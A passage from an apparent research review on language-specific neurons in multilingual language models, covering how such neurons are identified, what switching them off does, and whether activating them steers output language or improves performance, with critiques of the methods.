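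The similarity curve in Llama-2-70B is also consistent with these results. Suppose a sentence vector is the sum of a meaning part 10 units long and a language part 1 unit long, with the meaning part and the parts for different languages all at right angles to one another. Two translations share the meaning part but have different language parts, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though they can still be distinguished by their language parts.

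Martins and Dunn go further and conclude that language remains the major factor in how the sentence vectors are organised, even when the content is the same. Their comparison with centres cannot establish this, because it measures how far a sentence is from the average of each language, and no centre represents the sentence's content. A direct test would compare a Portuguese sentence's distance from its own Spanish translation with its distance from an unrelated Portuguese sentence.

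Averaging over a sentence also makes a weak signal look strong, because differences between individual words tend to cancel out while a constant trace of the language remains. If the vectors in the example above were averages over 25 independent tokens, the difference at a single token would be a fifth as large relative to the variation between tokens, and choosing the nearer centre would be right only about two thirds of the time. The model computes its next word at a single position, so a signal that is clear in a sentence average may be much harder to find there.

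Another possibility is that the classifier simply recognises words. It did best at layer 1, where the vectors have changed little from the ones the model looked up for each token. Another of Martins and Dunn's experiments suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They collected 70 sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", and put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence in front of each one. They left the added sentence out of the average, so the words they measured were the same every time and any change had to come from the context through attention. The vectors shifted with the language of the context, but much less in the first and last layers than in between. The middle layers therefore carry some information about language beyond the spelling of the words.

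At layer 15, all these short sentences were closest to the French centre, even those that followed a clearly Spanish or Portuguese sentence. The centres came from parliamentary speeches, so they probably reflect the type and length of the text as well as its language.

Martins and Dunn acknowledge that they tested only one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Their results don't show that language is equally recoverable from every layer of Llama-2-70B, which has five times as many layers. They do show that a middle layer can retain the language, and that counting selective neurons is a poor way to find out whether it has. None of these tests changes the model's activations to see how its answers change, so they don't show whether the model uses the information.

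### How much do languages share their neurons?

Estimates of how many neurons two languages share vary as much as estimates of where the neurons lie. The 25% overlap between Chinese and Japanese under LAPE is far above chance, since two random sets of the same size in Llama-2-70B would share only about a dozen neurons out of 5,000. Tang and colleagues attribute the overlap to the characters the two writing systems share. Under average precision, no pair of languages in XGLM-564M reached 5%.

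These figures come from different models, but average precision alone could produce a large gap because it penalizes neurons shared between languages. A neuron that responds equally to Chinese and Japanese and to nothing else scores about 0.5 for each, so it is unlikely to be among the 1,000 highest- or lowest-scoring neurons in the whole model.

The small overlaps in XGLM-564M also don't reflect how closely the languages are related. Chinese and Japanese share 27 of their 2,000 neurons and French and Spanish share 57, but the largest overlap is 93, between French and Chinese. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons in a model of this size would share about 18. The overlap between related languages stands out more in BLOOM. French and Spanish share 168 neurons in the 560-million-parameter version, or 8.4%, so the 5% limit does not hold for every model. In the 3-billion-parameter version they share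 98.

Armstrong and colleagues report even smaller overlaps. The largest is between Spanish and Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the shared neurons make up 0.29% of all the neurons in either set. Two random sets of that size would reach about 1%, so the languages share fewer neurons than expected by chance. This is partly because the measure makes a neuron's shares over the four kinds of text add up to 100%, so a high share for Spanish leaves less for Chinese.

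Tang and colleagues' counts imply that each language-specific neuron serves an average of 1.4 languages in Llama-2-7B and 1.5 in Llama-2-70B, if the selected neurons make up 1% of each model's neurons, as their method specifies. These averages don't support their observation that neurons in larger models tend to serve a single language.

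## What happens when language-specific neurons are switched off?

Overlap counts show how many neurons two languages share, but not how much either language depends on them. To measure that dependence, researchers switch off one language's neurons, test the model in every language, and repeat this for each language. The results form a damage matrix, with a row for each language whose neurons are switched off and a column for each language tested. The entry in the French row and Spanish column is the damage to Spanish from switching off French neurons.

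Each row of the table gives the language whose neurons are switched off, and each column gives the language tested. If the neurons matter for one language only, performance should drop only on the diagonal, where the two languages are the same. The French row shows which languages the model handles worse without the French neurons, and the French column shows which language's neurons lower performance in French most when they are switched off.

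### Perplexity and answer ratings

Tang and colleagues first set each language's LAPE neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero, one language at a time, and measured the change in perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. The text was all from after September 2022, so the model could not have seen it in training. The large increases were mostly in the language whose neurons had been zeroed. Chinese and Japanese were an exception, since zeroing either language's neurons also caused a large increase in the other. Tang and colleagues found similar patterns in BLOOM, Mistral, OPT and Phi-2.

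Whether the damage falls mainly on the targeted language depends on how the neurons are chosen. When Tang and colleagues computed the entropy from average activations instead of firing probabilities, the damage spread further, and removing Indonesian neurons also hurt Spanish. They also trained the model separately on instructions in each language and removed the parameters that changed little for one or two languages but a lot for the others. The resulting damage showed no clear pattern by language.

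Wikipedia articles in different languages also differ in subject, which could account for part of the damage. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) compares language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with neurons that respond to text about a particular culture. Zeroing the culture neurons raised perplexity on text about that culture more than zeroing the language neurons did. About 76% of the effect remained when the researchers zeroed only the culture neurons that were not also language-specific. A rise in perplexity on French Wikipedia could therefore partly reflect lost knowledge about France.

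For their second matrix, Tang and colleagues asked Llama-2-70B open-ended questions in six languages and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Indonesian | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.16 | 3.70 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.42 | 3.53 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.56 | 3.64 |
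| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.37 | 3.49 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.59 | 3.01 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.34 | 3.14 |
| Indonesian | 3.67 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 2.67 | 2.84 | 3.21 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 2.74 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 3.59 | 2.74 |

Removing the Chinese neurons lowers the score for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing the same kind of random set lowers it only to 4.18. In every language's column, the score is lowest when that language's own neurons are removed, so each language depends most on the neurons LAPE assigns to it.

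The rows look much less specific. Removing the Spanish neurons lowers the French score to 2.57, almost as far as removing the French neurons does (2.50). Compared with random removal, removing the Spanish neurons lowers French by 1.65 points but Spanish by only 1.34. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowers Vietnamese by 0.79 points, French by 1.03 and Spanish by 0.86. Across the table, a language loses 1.38 points on average when its own neurons are removed and 0.62 when another language's neurons are removed. Some of these differences may be noise, because random removal alone raised the Indonesian score by 0.26, but noise of that size would not explain a loss of a full point.

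Tang and colleagues describe the effect on other languages in the perplexity test as negligible, which doesn't fit the ratings. One reason could be that the two tests used models of different sizes. Another could be that a perplexity test always gives the model the correct preceding text, whereas a model writing an answer continues from its own words. One wrong word early in an answer can then lead to others, so slight damage to French could produce a poor French answer.

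Results differ again on multiple-choice tests. *CRANE* (2026) reports that switching off LAPE neurons in Llama-2-7B changed reading comprehension scores only slightly, and by similar amounts in all languages. Switching off the neurons that *CRANE* selects by their relevance to the model's output had a larger effect, lowering accuracy on Vietnamese questions from 37% to 22%. The questions have four options, so guessing would get 25% right, and the intact model had little ability to begin with.

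### What the damaged text looks like

In one example, Tang and colleagues ask Llama-2-70B, in Simplified Chinese, to imagine standing on top of Mount Everest and describe the view and its emotions. The intact model answers in Simplified Chinese. With its Chinese neurons switched off, it begins in Traditional Chinese, the older character set still used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, then repeats its first sentence in English and returns to Traditional Chinese. When it names the mountain again, Latin letters replace two of the five characters. The answer still makes sense and describes a climber who reaches the summit and feels excited.

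The change of characters suggests that some of these neurons are specific to a script rather than to Chinese as a whole. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* provides more direct evidence from Hindi in Llama-3-8B. Some neurons count as Hindi-specific when the text is in Hindi script but not in Latin letters. Replacing their activations with averages from other text raised perplexity on Hindi more than sevenfold. Doing the same to neurons selected for Hindi in both scripts had only modest effects.

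Switching off language neurons can have at least three outcomes:

- The model switches to another language and gives a sensible answer there.
- It mixes languages or scripts, as in the Everest answer, but the meaning remains clear.
- It produces text that no longer makes sense in any language.

If the answer is sensible but in English, the model probably understood the question and lost only its ability or tendency to write in the language of the question. We can't tell from a nonsensical answer which step failed.

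Similar interventions can affect models differently. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) ranks neurons by how much they seem to move the model's internal state toward the output language, then reports the effects of switching off the top 1,000. Llama-3-8B often produced gibberish, but sometimes gave a coherent, relevant answer in another language, such as English. Aya Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use, produced fewer badly broken sentences but often repeated itself.

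Perplexity cannot separate these outcomes. Suppose that, without its French neurons, a model moves nine tenths of its probability to English words at every step but ranks the French words exactly as before. Each correct French token then has a tenth of its former probability $p_t$, and

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln(0.1\,p_t)\right) = 10 \times \mathrm{PPL}$$

Perplexity rises tenfold even though the model's knowledge of French is unchanged. A low answer rating is also ambiguous unless the researchers check which language the answer is in.

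### A collapse in summarisation

Zhao and colleagues report the largest effect. They switched off the neurons that PLND selects for each language, about 0.13% of the total, in two chat models, Vicuna and Mistral. Both models' scores for summarising articles in one sentence fell almost to zero on ROUGE-L, a 0 to 100 scale based on the longest sequence of words that a summary and a reference summary share in the same order.

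| Vicuna | French | Chinese | Spanish | Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 14.2 | 61.1 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 26.6 |
| Random neurons off | 14.1 | 61.6 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 26.7 |
| Selected neurons off | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Mistral's average fell from 25.8 to 0.21, while removing random neurons left it at 25.7.

The models probably did not just switch to English. A good English summary of a French article would score badly against a French reference, but it would still match some names and numbers. The models' scores were too low for many such matches, and Zhao and colleagues report that the models no longer generated meaningful content.

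It is harder to tell whether the models lost one language or broke down altogether. One test is to switch off the French neurons and ask for summaries of English articles, but this comparison covers only French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The random neurons are also a weak control, because most of them affect the model far less than the ones PLND selects. A better control would remove equally influential neurons chosen without regard to language. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) argues that altering a few critical neurons can severely impair a model's general language abilities, because word prediction, grammar and coherence depend on one another. A collapse alone therefore doesn't show that the neurons are specific to one language.

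Zhao and colleagues tested Vicuna's reading comprehension after removing neurons from separate groups of layers. Removing the Spanish neurons from the middle layers lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 28.6% in Spanish and from 57.5% to 29.5% in English, which suggests that much of the loss comes from general damage to the model. In the summarisation test, they removed selected neurons from all layers, so English summaries would probably have got worse as well.

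The damage in Mistral was more selective. The same intervention lowered the Spanish score from 54.1% to 44.9% and the English score from 57.1% to 50.3%. In the mathematics test described earlier, which left the selected neurons in middle-layer attention on, the English score did not fall. The summarisation collapse may therefore combine a language-specific loss with damage to attention neurons also used for English.

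### Which language does the model turn to next?

If a model can switch to another language when one language's neurons are switched off, disabling several languages in turn should show which it is most likely to use. Gurgurov and colleagues tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B 70 questions in English while switching off the neurons for more and more languages.

| Neurons switched off | Languages that appeared in the answers |
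|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian in a few cases |
| English and French | Mostly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| Spanish, Italian and Portuguese as well | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
| German, Russian and Arabic as well | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

Some answers were still in English, Spanish or French after the neurons for that language were switched off. Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, behaved similarly but turned to other languages in a slightly different order.

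Gurgurov and colleagues call this a "fallback" mechanism and see it as evidence of an internal ranking of languages. But the intervention may affect the order. Related languages share neurons, so switching off French probably weakens Spanish and Italian too, which could explain why Russian became more common than either. Thai and Vietnamese may have appeared at the end partly because they were not among the study's 21 languages, so the researchers had identified no neurons for them and could not switch them off directly.

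Switching neurons off in the usual sense, by setting their activations to zero, did not produce the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, so Gurgurov and colleagues set them to −1. In Mistral-Nemo, no value from 0 to −2 was enough, and they used −2.5. The Swish function's output never goes below about −0.28. If these values replace that output, as the description of the method suggests, the neurons could never reach them on their own, and a neuron that normally pushes toward English would push away from it. The experiment therefore shows the effect of actively suppressing English rather than just removing the English neurons' contribution.

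It is less surprising that setting the neurons to zero was not enough, given how few English neurons there were. LAPE found only 61 in Llama-3.1-8B at the usual 1% setting, compared with 269 for French. Sarasua and Saralegi (2025), in *Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?* (Basque for "Language-specific neurons in LLMs?"), measured a damage matrix for the same model with English, French, Spanish and Basque. Zeroing the French, Spanish or Basque neurons mainly damaged that language, but zeroing the English neurons did not mainly damage English.

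Sarasua and Saralegi then tested Llama-eus-8B, a version of the model trained further on Basque text. It had only about 17% fewer Basque neurons, and Basque still had more neurons than any other language, but zeroing the Basque neurons no longer harmed Basque the most. They suggest that a model's knowledge of a language spreads over many more neurons as the language becomes one of its main ones. They present this as a hypothesis, but comparing the two models supports it better than comparing English with Basque could, because only the training changes. LAPE may also miss the neurons that matter for a model's main languages, as the earlier results for English suggest.

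### Neurons that several languages share

LAPE favours neurons that serve few languages, so its sets may leave out much of what a language relies on. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, changed the score to let in more shared neurons:

$$\mathrm{score} = \mathrm{LAPE} - \lambda \max_k p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the same firing probability as in LAPE and $\lambda$ is a weight. The method again keeps the lowest 1%. The second term lowers the score of neurons that fire often in at least one language, so some of them qualify even though they serve several languages. Zhang and colleagues counted the languages in which each selected neuron's firing rate exceeded a threshold. They called a neuron language-specific if it exceeded the threshold in exactly one of their ten languages, language-related if it did so in two to nine, and general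 if it did so in all ten.

Tang and colleagues use "language-specific" more loosely, so the Spanish neurons they switched off included some shared with French. This helps explain the damage to the model's French.

Zhang and colleagues tested MistralMathOctopus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for multilingual mathematics, on school mathematics problems. Switching off a language's specific neurons lowered the model's accuracy in that language, and also switching off the language's related neurons lowered accuracy further. English was again the exception, losing almost no accuracy.

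Part of the extra damage could come from the size of the larger set. The languages other than English had on average 613 specific and 2,006 related neurons, so the combined set was more than four times as large. But if size were the only cause, switching off the combined set should have damaged the other languages too, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on them. They infer that a language shares its related neurons with many partners, so that no single partner loses many of its own. For example, if French shared each of 2,000 neurons with two of the other nine languages, spread evenly, switching them all off would remove only about 440 neurons from each of the nine.

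This result contrasts with the heavy damage to French when Tang and colleagues removed the Spanish neurons, but the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. It is also unclear from the mathematics scores which kind of ability the model lost, because Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the text was in the expected language. A model that solved a French problem correctly but replied in English would score zero.

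## Can the neurons be used to set the output language or improve a weak language?

Switching off a language's neurons can stop a model from producing that language, so researchers have also tried activating them to make a model use it. This could set the language of the answer, which helps when a model understands an Indonesian question but replies in English. It could also make the model better at Indonesian, so that it translates more accurately or answers more questions correctly. The two effects are easy to confuse in a test, because a good answer usually scores higher when it is in the right language, even if the model has become no better at the task.

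### Steering when the prompt doesn't name a language

To steer a model toward a language, Tang and colleagues hold that language's neurons at their mean activation on text in the language, while Kojima and colleagues use the median. For example, if a French neuron averages 1.2 on French text and about zero on English text, steering holds it at 1.2 while the model reads an English prompt. Later layers then receive roughly what they would get from French text.

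Tang and colleagues steered Llama-2-70B as it answered questions in six languages. On average, the share of answers in the question's language rose from 70% to 96%, and for Indonesian it rose from 40% to 99%. They also asked a question in Spanish while zeroing the Spanish neurons and activating the Chinese ones. The model wrote a sensible answer in Chinese, apart from the word "Time" at the start.

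Answer quality changed much less. GPT-4's average rating rose from 3.79 to 3.95 out of 10, and the Vietnamese rating fell from 3.70 to 3.57. Tang and colleagues call the improvement remarkable, but the Indonesian rating rose only 0.12 points even though more than half of the answers had changed language. Either GPT-4's ratings depended little on the language of an answer, or the steered answers had worse content, which offset the gain from the change of language.

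In Kojima and colleagues' test with an empty prompt, overwriting 2,000 neurons raised XGLM-564M's average share of texts in the target language from 9.3% to 88.3% across six languages. In Llama-2-7B the average rose only from 14.5% to 35.7%. English inflates both Llama-2-7B averages, because the model wrote English 83% of the time without steering. Over the other five languages, its average rose from 0.8% to 25%, with 50% for Chinese but only 7% for French.

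The gap between the models has at least two possible causes. Two thousand neurons are 0.9% of the total in XGLM-564M but only 0.15% in Llama-2-7B, where an equal share would be about 12,300. Llama-2 also tends much more strongly to write English, which made up 90% of its training text, compared with 49% for XGLM. Because the two models differ in both respects, Kojima and colleagues' results can't show which cause matters more. The amount of training text in the target language may matter less. After steering, the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM wrote German 86% of the time and Japanese 97% of the time, although neither is among its listed training languages. Some German and Japanese text probably got into the training data by accident.

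A different prompt reverses the ranking of the two models. When Kojima and colleagues asked for a translation "into a target language" without naming one, steering raised the average share of Llama-2-7B's outputs in the intended language from 1% to 67% on one set of sentences. XGLM-564M reached only 8%, and tended to write the word "Deutsch" when its German neurons were active. Llama-2 can therefore be steered fairly well when the task already calls for a language other than English, which an empty prompt does not.

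Gurgurov and colleagues changed the intervention itself. Instead of replacing a neuron's activation $a_i$, they add the neuron's mean activation in the target language, $b_i$:

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + b_i$$

They also multiply the activations of the unwanted language's neurons by zero, and call the combination "language arithmetic". Suppose $b_i$ is 1.5 and the neuron's activations on two successive tokens are 0.1 and 0.9. Replacing both activations with 1.5 erases the difference between the tokens, while adding 1.5 gives 1.6 and 2.4, which preserves it.

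The test used Llama-3.1-8B and six short questions, such as "What is your name?", in 21 languages. The aim was to make the model answer in a different language from the question. The table shows how often this worked with the 5% of neurons that had the lowest LAPE scores.

| Intervention | Activate target language only | Also switch off the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Replace activations | 32.8% | 42.8% |
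| Add activations | 43.3% | 55.4% |

The comparison uses the same model, neurons and questions throughout. Gurgurov and colleagues think addition works better because it disrupts the model less. Addition is also a stronger intervention, since the sum exceeds the mean whenever the neuron is already active, and this may explain part of the gain. The success rate measures only the language of the answer, so a fluent but irrelevant answer in the right language would also count.

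*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* compares several values that a researcher could write into the neurons, using small versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3, a model family for Southeast Asian languages. The best choices were a neuron's highest or median average activation over sentences in the target language. With these, the study reports that steering succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. But it defines success as any increase in

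$$\delta = \ln p(\text{answer in the target language}) - \ln p(\text{answer in the original language})$$

Suppose a model completing an Indonesian sentence assigns a probability of 0.60 to the Indonesian answer and 0.001 to the Chinese one. If steering changes these to 0.59 and 0.002, the attempt counts as a success, although the model would still answer in Indonesian.

The results from zeroing the neurons are another reason for caution. Setting the English neurons to zero should not steer a model toward English, yet it counted as successful steering from Indonesian to English on 84% to 100% of items, depending on the model. Across all target languages, zeroing succeeded about 41% of the time, compared with about 90% for the best values. So amplification does shift the probabilities toward the target language, but the high score for English is not evidence of this.

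### What changes when the prompt names the language?

None of the prompts so far named the output language, although Tang and colleagues' questions implied it. Most users who want German can ask for it. Kojima and colleagues tested what steering the German neurons of Llama-2-7B adds when the prompt already asks for German. The table includes BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in a reference translation.

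| Prompt | Output in German, unsteered | Output in German, steered | BLEU, unsteered | BLEU, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0% | 23% | – | – |
| "Translate an English sentence into a target language" | 0% | 66% | 2.6 | 17.7 |
| "Translate an English sentence into German" | 96% | 99% | 32.8 | 24.4 |

The two translation prompts are directly comparable, and naming German in the prompt produces more German text and better translations than steering toward German does. Adding steering to the explicit prompt raises the share of German text by another three percentage points but lowers BLEU by 8.4 points. Setting 2,000 activations to fixed values must therefore disturb something besides the choice of language.

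Naming a language in the prompt also makes it hard to steer the model to a different one. When the prompt asked for German or Japanese, activating another language's neurons usually produced that other language at most 3% of the time. The exception was activating the Chinese neurons when the prompt asked for Japanese, which produced Chinese 96% of the time. Kojima and colleagues suggest that naming a language activates its own neurons, which offset the steering, and that Chinese and Japanese neurons are too similar in this model for the offset to work.

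The amplification study finds the same contrast in newer models. When SeaLLMs-v3-7B translated from English into 16 languages, steering raised average BLEU by 10.1 points if the prompt left the target language open, but lowered it by 0.6 points if the prompt named the language. For French, steering raised the score from 0.3 to 25.0 when the prompt did not name the language, and lowered it from 30.5 to 29.1 when it did.

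In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the case that matters most in practice, in which an instruction-tuned model is told what language to write in. They gave four models English prompts that named one of six output languages and asked for answers to questions or summaries of news articles. They selected and overwrote neurons as Kojima and colleagues did. The table shows the share of outputs not in Japanese before and after steering.

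| Model | Answers to questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 28% → 22% | 100% → 98% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 19% → 16% | 4% → 10% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7% → 2% | 3% → 2% |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 72% → 25% | 85% → 46% |

Xie and colleagues report an average reduction of 0.83% in undesired output across all models, tasks and languages. A plain average of the 48 changes they list is about 2.5 percentage points, but about 70% of that comes from the two Japanese results for BLOOMZ, a multilingual model. Without those two, the average is about 0.8 points. The share of BLOOMZ's Indonesian summaries in the wrong language rose from 13% to 34%.

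The averages are small partly because some models had little left to fix. Before steering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of wrong-language output never exceeded 14% in any language. But none of Llama-2-Chat 7B's Japanese, Chinese or Hindi summaries were in the requested language, and steering changed these figures by at most two percentage points. An explicit instruction is enough when the model has no strong reason to prefer one language. In the remaining failures, the model writes in another language, usually English, despite the instruction, so steering has to overcome a stronger preference. Xie and colleagues cite earlier evidence that English-only instruction tuning strengthens this preference.

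They also looked at the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Steering usually moved target-language tokens up the list, but often not to first place. Their models always chose the most likely token, so raising a Japanese token from 3% to 30% would not change the output if an English one was still at 50%. Kojima and colleagues used random sampling with the empty prompt, which would produce the Japanese token about 30% of the time. By the amplification study's measure, the same change would be a success if the Japanese answer became more likely relative to the English one.

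In the Japanese question-answering test, steering moved 20% of Llama-2-Chat 7B's answers into the right language but also moved 16% into a wrong one. It substantially changed the content of more than 90% of answers, improving some and worsening others, which helps explain why task scores rose by only 0.1% on average. Xie and colleagues also tried switching off the English neurons at the same time, but this usually made the results worse. The same idea had helped in Gurgurov and colleagues' test, where the prompt named no language.

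The 99% that Tang and colleagues report for Indonesian can't be compared directly with the 0.83% that Xie and colleagues report. Tang and colleagues steered a 70-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning and asked the questions in the target language. Xie and colleagues used much smaller chat models and wrote their prompts in English. The method of selecting neurons probably doesn't explain Xie and colleagues' lower figure. On Japanese summaries from Llama-2-Chat 7B, neurons selected by average precision moved 1.6% of outputs into the right language, while those selected by LAPE, the method Tang and colleagues use, moved only 0.1%.

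*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports more success with a different choice of neurons. It locates the points in a text where a model unintentionally switches language, traces the switches to neurons in the late layers, and edits those neurons. According to the study, this reduces language confusion and preserves the model's general competence. The result is compatible with Xie and colleagues' findings, because a neuron can help cause a switch without responding mainly to a single language.

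### Does the model become better at the language?

Zhao and colleagues tuned only the neurons that PLND selects for a language, using 400 documents, and reported average improvements of 3.6% for high-resource languages and 2.3% for low-resource ones. Unlike steering, tuning changes the weights permanently, so the model can learn something new. The gains would show that these neurons are the right ones to train only if tuning an equal number of other neurons on the same documents produced smaller gains.

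Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, compared language-specific neurons with random ones in a different setting and found that the language-specific neurons had no advantage. They asked whether a model that learns a task in English can use another language's neurons to do the task better in that language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on 100,000 English examples of natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested the models in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu.

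Overwriting the LAPE neurons with their mean activations changed Llama 3.1's accuracy on the inference task from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. On a second task, where the model has to search a passage for the answer to a question, the same intervention lowered exact matches in Chinese from 56% to 10%. Tuning only the English neurons, only the target language's neurons, or both barely changed accuracy on the inference task, and tuning random neurons gave similar results.

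Two features of the experiment limit how far this null result counts against Zhao and colleagues' gains. First, Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers and the part of the model that outputs the label in every version, so the comparison shows only that the choice of feed-forward neurons made no difference when much else could change too. Second, the training examples were all in English. Vietnamese neurons seldom fire on English text, and training changes a neuron little when it is inactive. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether training these neurons on Vietnamese text would improve the model's Vietnamese.

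Mondal and colleagues suggest a more general reason for the failure. If a neuron helps with the task as well as the language, overwriting it with a fixed value destroys information the model needs. Steering also has less to improve on the inference task, because the model outputs one of three labels and so can't lose points by answering in the wrong language.

Gurgurov and colleagues disagree with the negative conclusion. They added to the neurons' activations instead of replacing them, did no task training, and report neutral effects or modest improvements for most language pairs in translation, question answering, reading comprehension and inference. They attribute the difference to their gentler intervention, their wider range of languages and the lack of task training. But models without task training also had more room to improve. For example, they had to follow a written request for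 an option number, so steering might have helped them format the answer. Hindi and Urdu gained from activating almost any language's neurons, which suggests that part of the effect is not specific to a language. Activating random neurons in the same way would help to measure that part.

The amplification study falls between these two results. It tested six models on commonsense reasoning and regional knowledge while amplifying the neurons of either the test language or another language. Amplifying the test language's own neurons changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Amplifying another language's neurons usually lowered it, by as much as 7.2 points, so the averages give little support to the idea that one language's neurons can improve performance in another. Some individual languages, including low-resource ones such as Quechua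 and Swahili, gained more than the average from their own neurons.

*LinguaMap* (2026) tunes selected layers instead of selected neurons. Gains from tuning whole layers would not show whether particular neurons within those layers matter, so they can't settle the disagreement between Zhao's group and Mondal's.

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) treat the two aims as one. They argue that a model knows more Hindi or Spanish than it shows, because English is its default and suppresses the other languages. If so, changing the default should also improve performance. To measure the default, they compare the probability that the model gives to tokens of the target language with the probability that it gives to English tokens, over the first three tokens of an answer:

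$$\Delta M = \sum_{u \in V_{\text{target}}} p(u) - \sum_{u \in V_{\text{English}}} p(u)$$

A model that puts 20% of its probability on Hindi tokens and 70% on English ones has a $\Delta M$ of −0.5. Saha and colleagues' method, Neural FOXP2, looks for units that respond more strongly to a Hindi prompt than to the same prompt in English, and that raise $\Delta M$ when the researchers increase them. They call these units language neurons, but the units are sparse features that an auxiliary network extracts from the activations. The method then pushes activations in the early to middle layers toward Hindi and away from English.

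This selection rule is stricter than LAPE, because a unit has to change the output as well as respond to the language. Saha and colleagues report that the method improves Llama-3 8B's Hindi and Spanish in translation, question answering, inference and summarisation without retraining. The improvement in translation or summarisation could come from more of the output being in the right language. The best test of suppressed ability would be to compare the steered model with an unsteered one explicitly told to write in Hindi. If the instructions alone produce the same scores, the method has changed the model's default language but not its ability in Hindi.

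## Are the neurons needed by one language, or does the selection method make them look so?

The experiments so far leave three doubts. A neuron can be active on French text without the model needing it to process French. Setting neurons to zero can damage a model in ways unrelated to language. The results may also depend on how researchers measure a neuron's importance, in which case a "French neuron" is partly a product of the method.

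### Neurons that fire but contribute little

LAPE uses only a neuron's gate value and ignores the second number that multiplies it. A neuron with a gate value of 2 and a second number of 0.01 counts as active but adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the gate with the product of the two numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Gates are positive on about a quarter of tokens, and the rate differs enough between languages for LAPE to use. The product is positive on about half of the tokens in every language, so its sign doesn't distinguish languages. Applying LAPE to the product instead of the gate reduced the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages from 22.8 to 4.5.

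*CRANE* reports that zeroing LAPE neurons in Llama-2-7B had little effect on multiple-choice tests, which were exams in English and Chinese and a reading test in Vietnamese. Zeroing the same number of random neurons did more damage in all nine combinations of removed and tested language. This makes sense if a random set includes neurons that every language uses. Multiple-choice tests may also miss neurons that matter for writing, since the model only has to pick an option.

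Some of the neurons that LAPE selects do matter to the target language. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distribution-aware method described below also selects 989 of LAPE's 4,587 neurons. Changing these 989 raised the prediction loss by an average of 0.265 nats in the target language and 0.001 in the others. Changing the remaining 3,598, nearly four fifths of the total, had a weaker and less specific effect, raising the loss by an average of 0.103 nats in the target language and 0.021 in the others.

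### Damage caused by zeroing

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) share Heimersheim and Nanda's worry that zeroing neurons puts a model in an unusual state. They worry more specifically about some neurons whose activations are up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, because even storing these neurons' values less precisely can be disastrous for the model.

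Methods that look for differences in activation tend to select neurons with unusually large activations. Suppose one neuron averages 20 on French text and 18 on English text, while another averages 1 on French and 0 on English. The first has the larger difference, although the second distinguishes the languages much more clearly. Zeroing the first would probably damage the model's performance in both languages.

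Hanna and colleagues direct this criticism at studies that look for a general "language network" inside a model, and it applies to some methods in this field more than others. An outlier that fires in every language has high entropy, so LAPE would exclude it. But PLND selects neurons that have a large effect on every text, as an outlier is likely to. Selecting outliers may explain part of the collapse in summarisation that Zhao and colleagues reported.

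Armstrong and colleagues excluded the most active 0.1% of neurons and subtracted the damage from zeroing random ones, and still found very large effects. The largest came from zeroing the Chinese neurons in Mistral-7B, which raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, multiplying perplexity by more than 5,000, but raised the loss on English by only 0.013. General damage to the model would have raised the English loss much more.

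Their test on English mathematics problems was less clear. Mistral-7B solved 34.7% of the problems without its Chinese neurons and 34.0% without random ones. Llama-3.2-3B solved 19.3% without its Chinese neurons and 29.3% without random ones. With 150 problems, a ten-point gap is about two standard errors, so chance could account for some of it. If the gap is real, the Chinese neurons in Llama-3.2-3B also help it solve mathematics problems in English.

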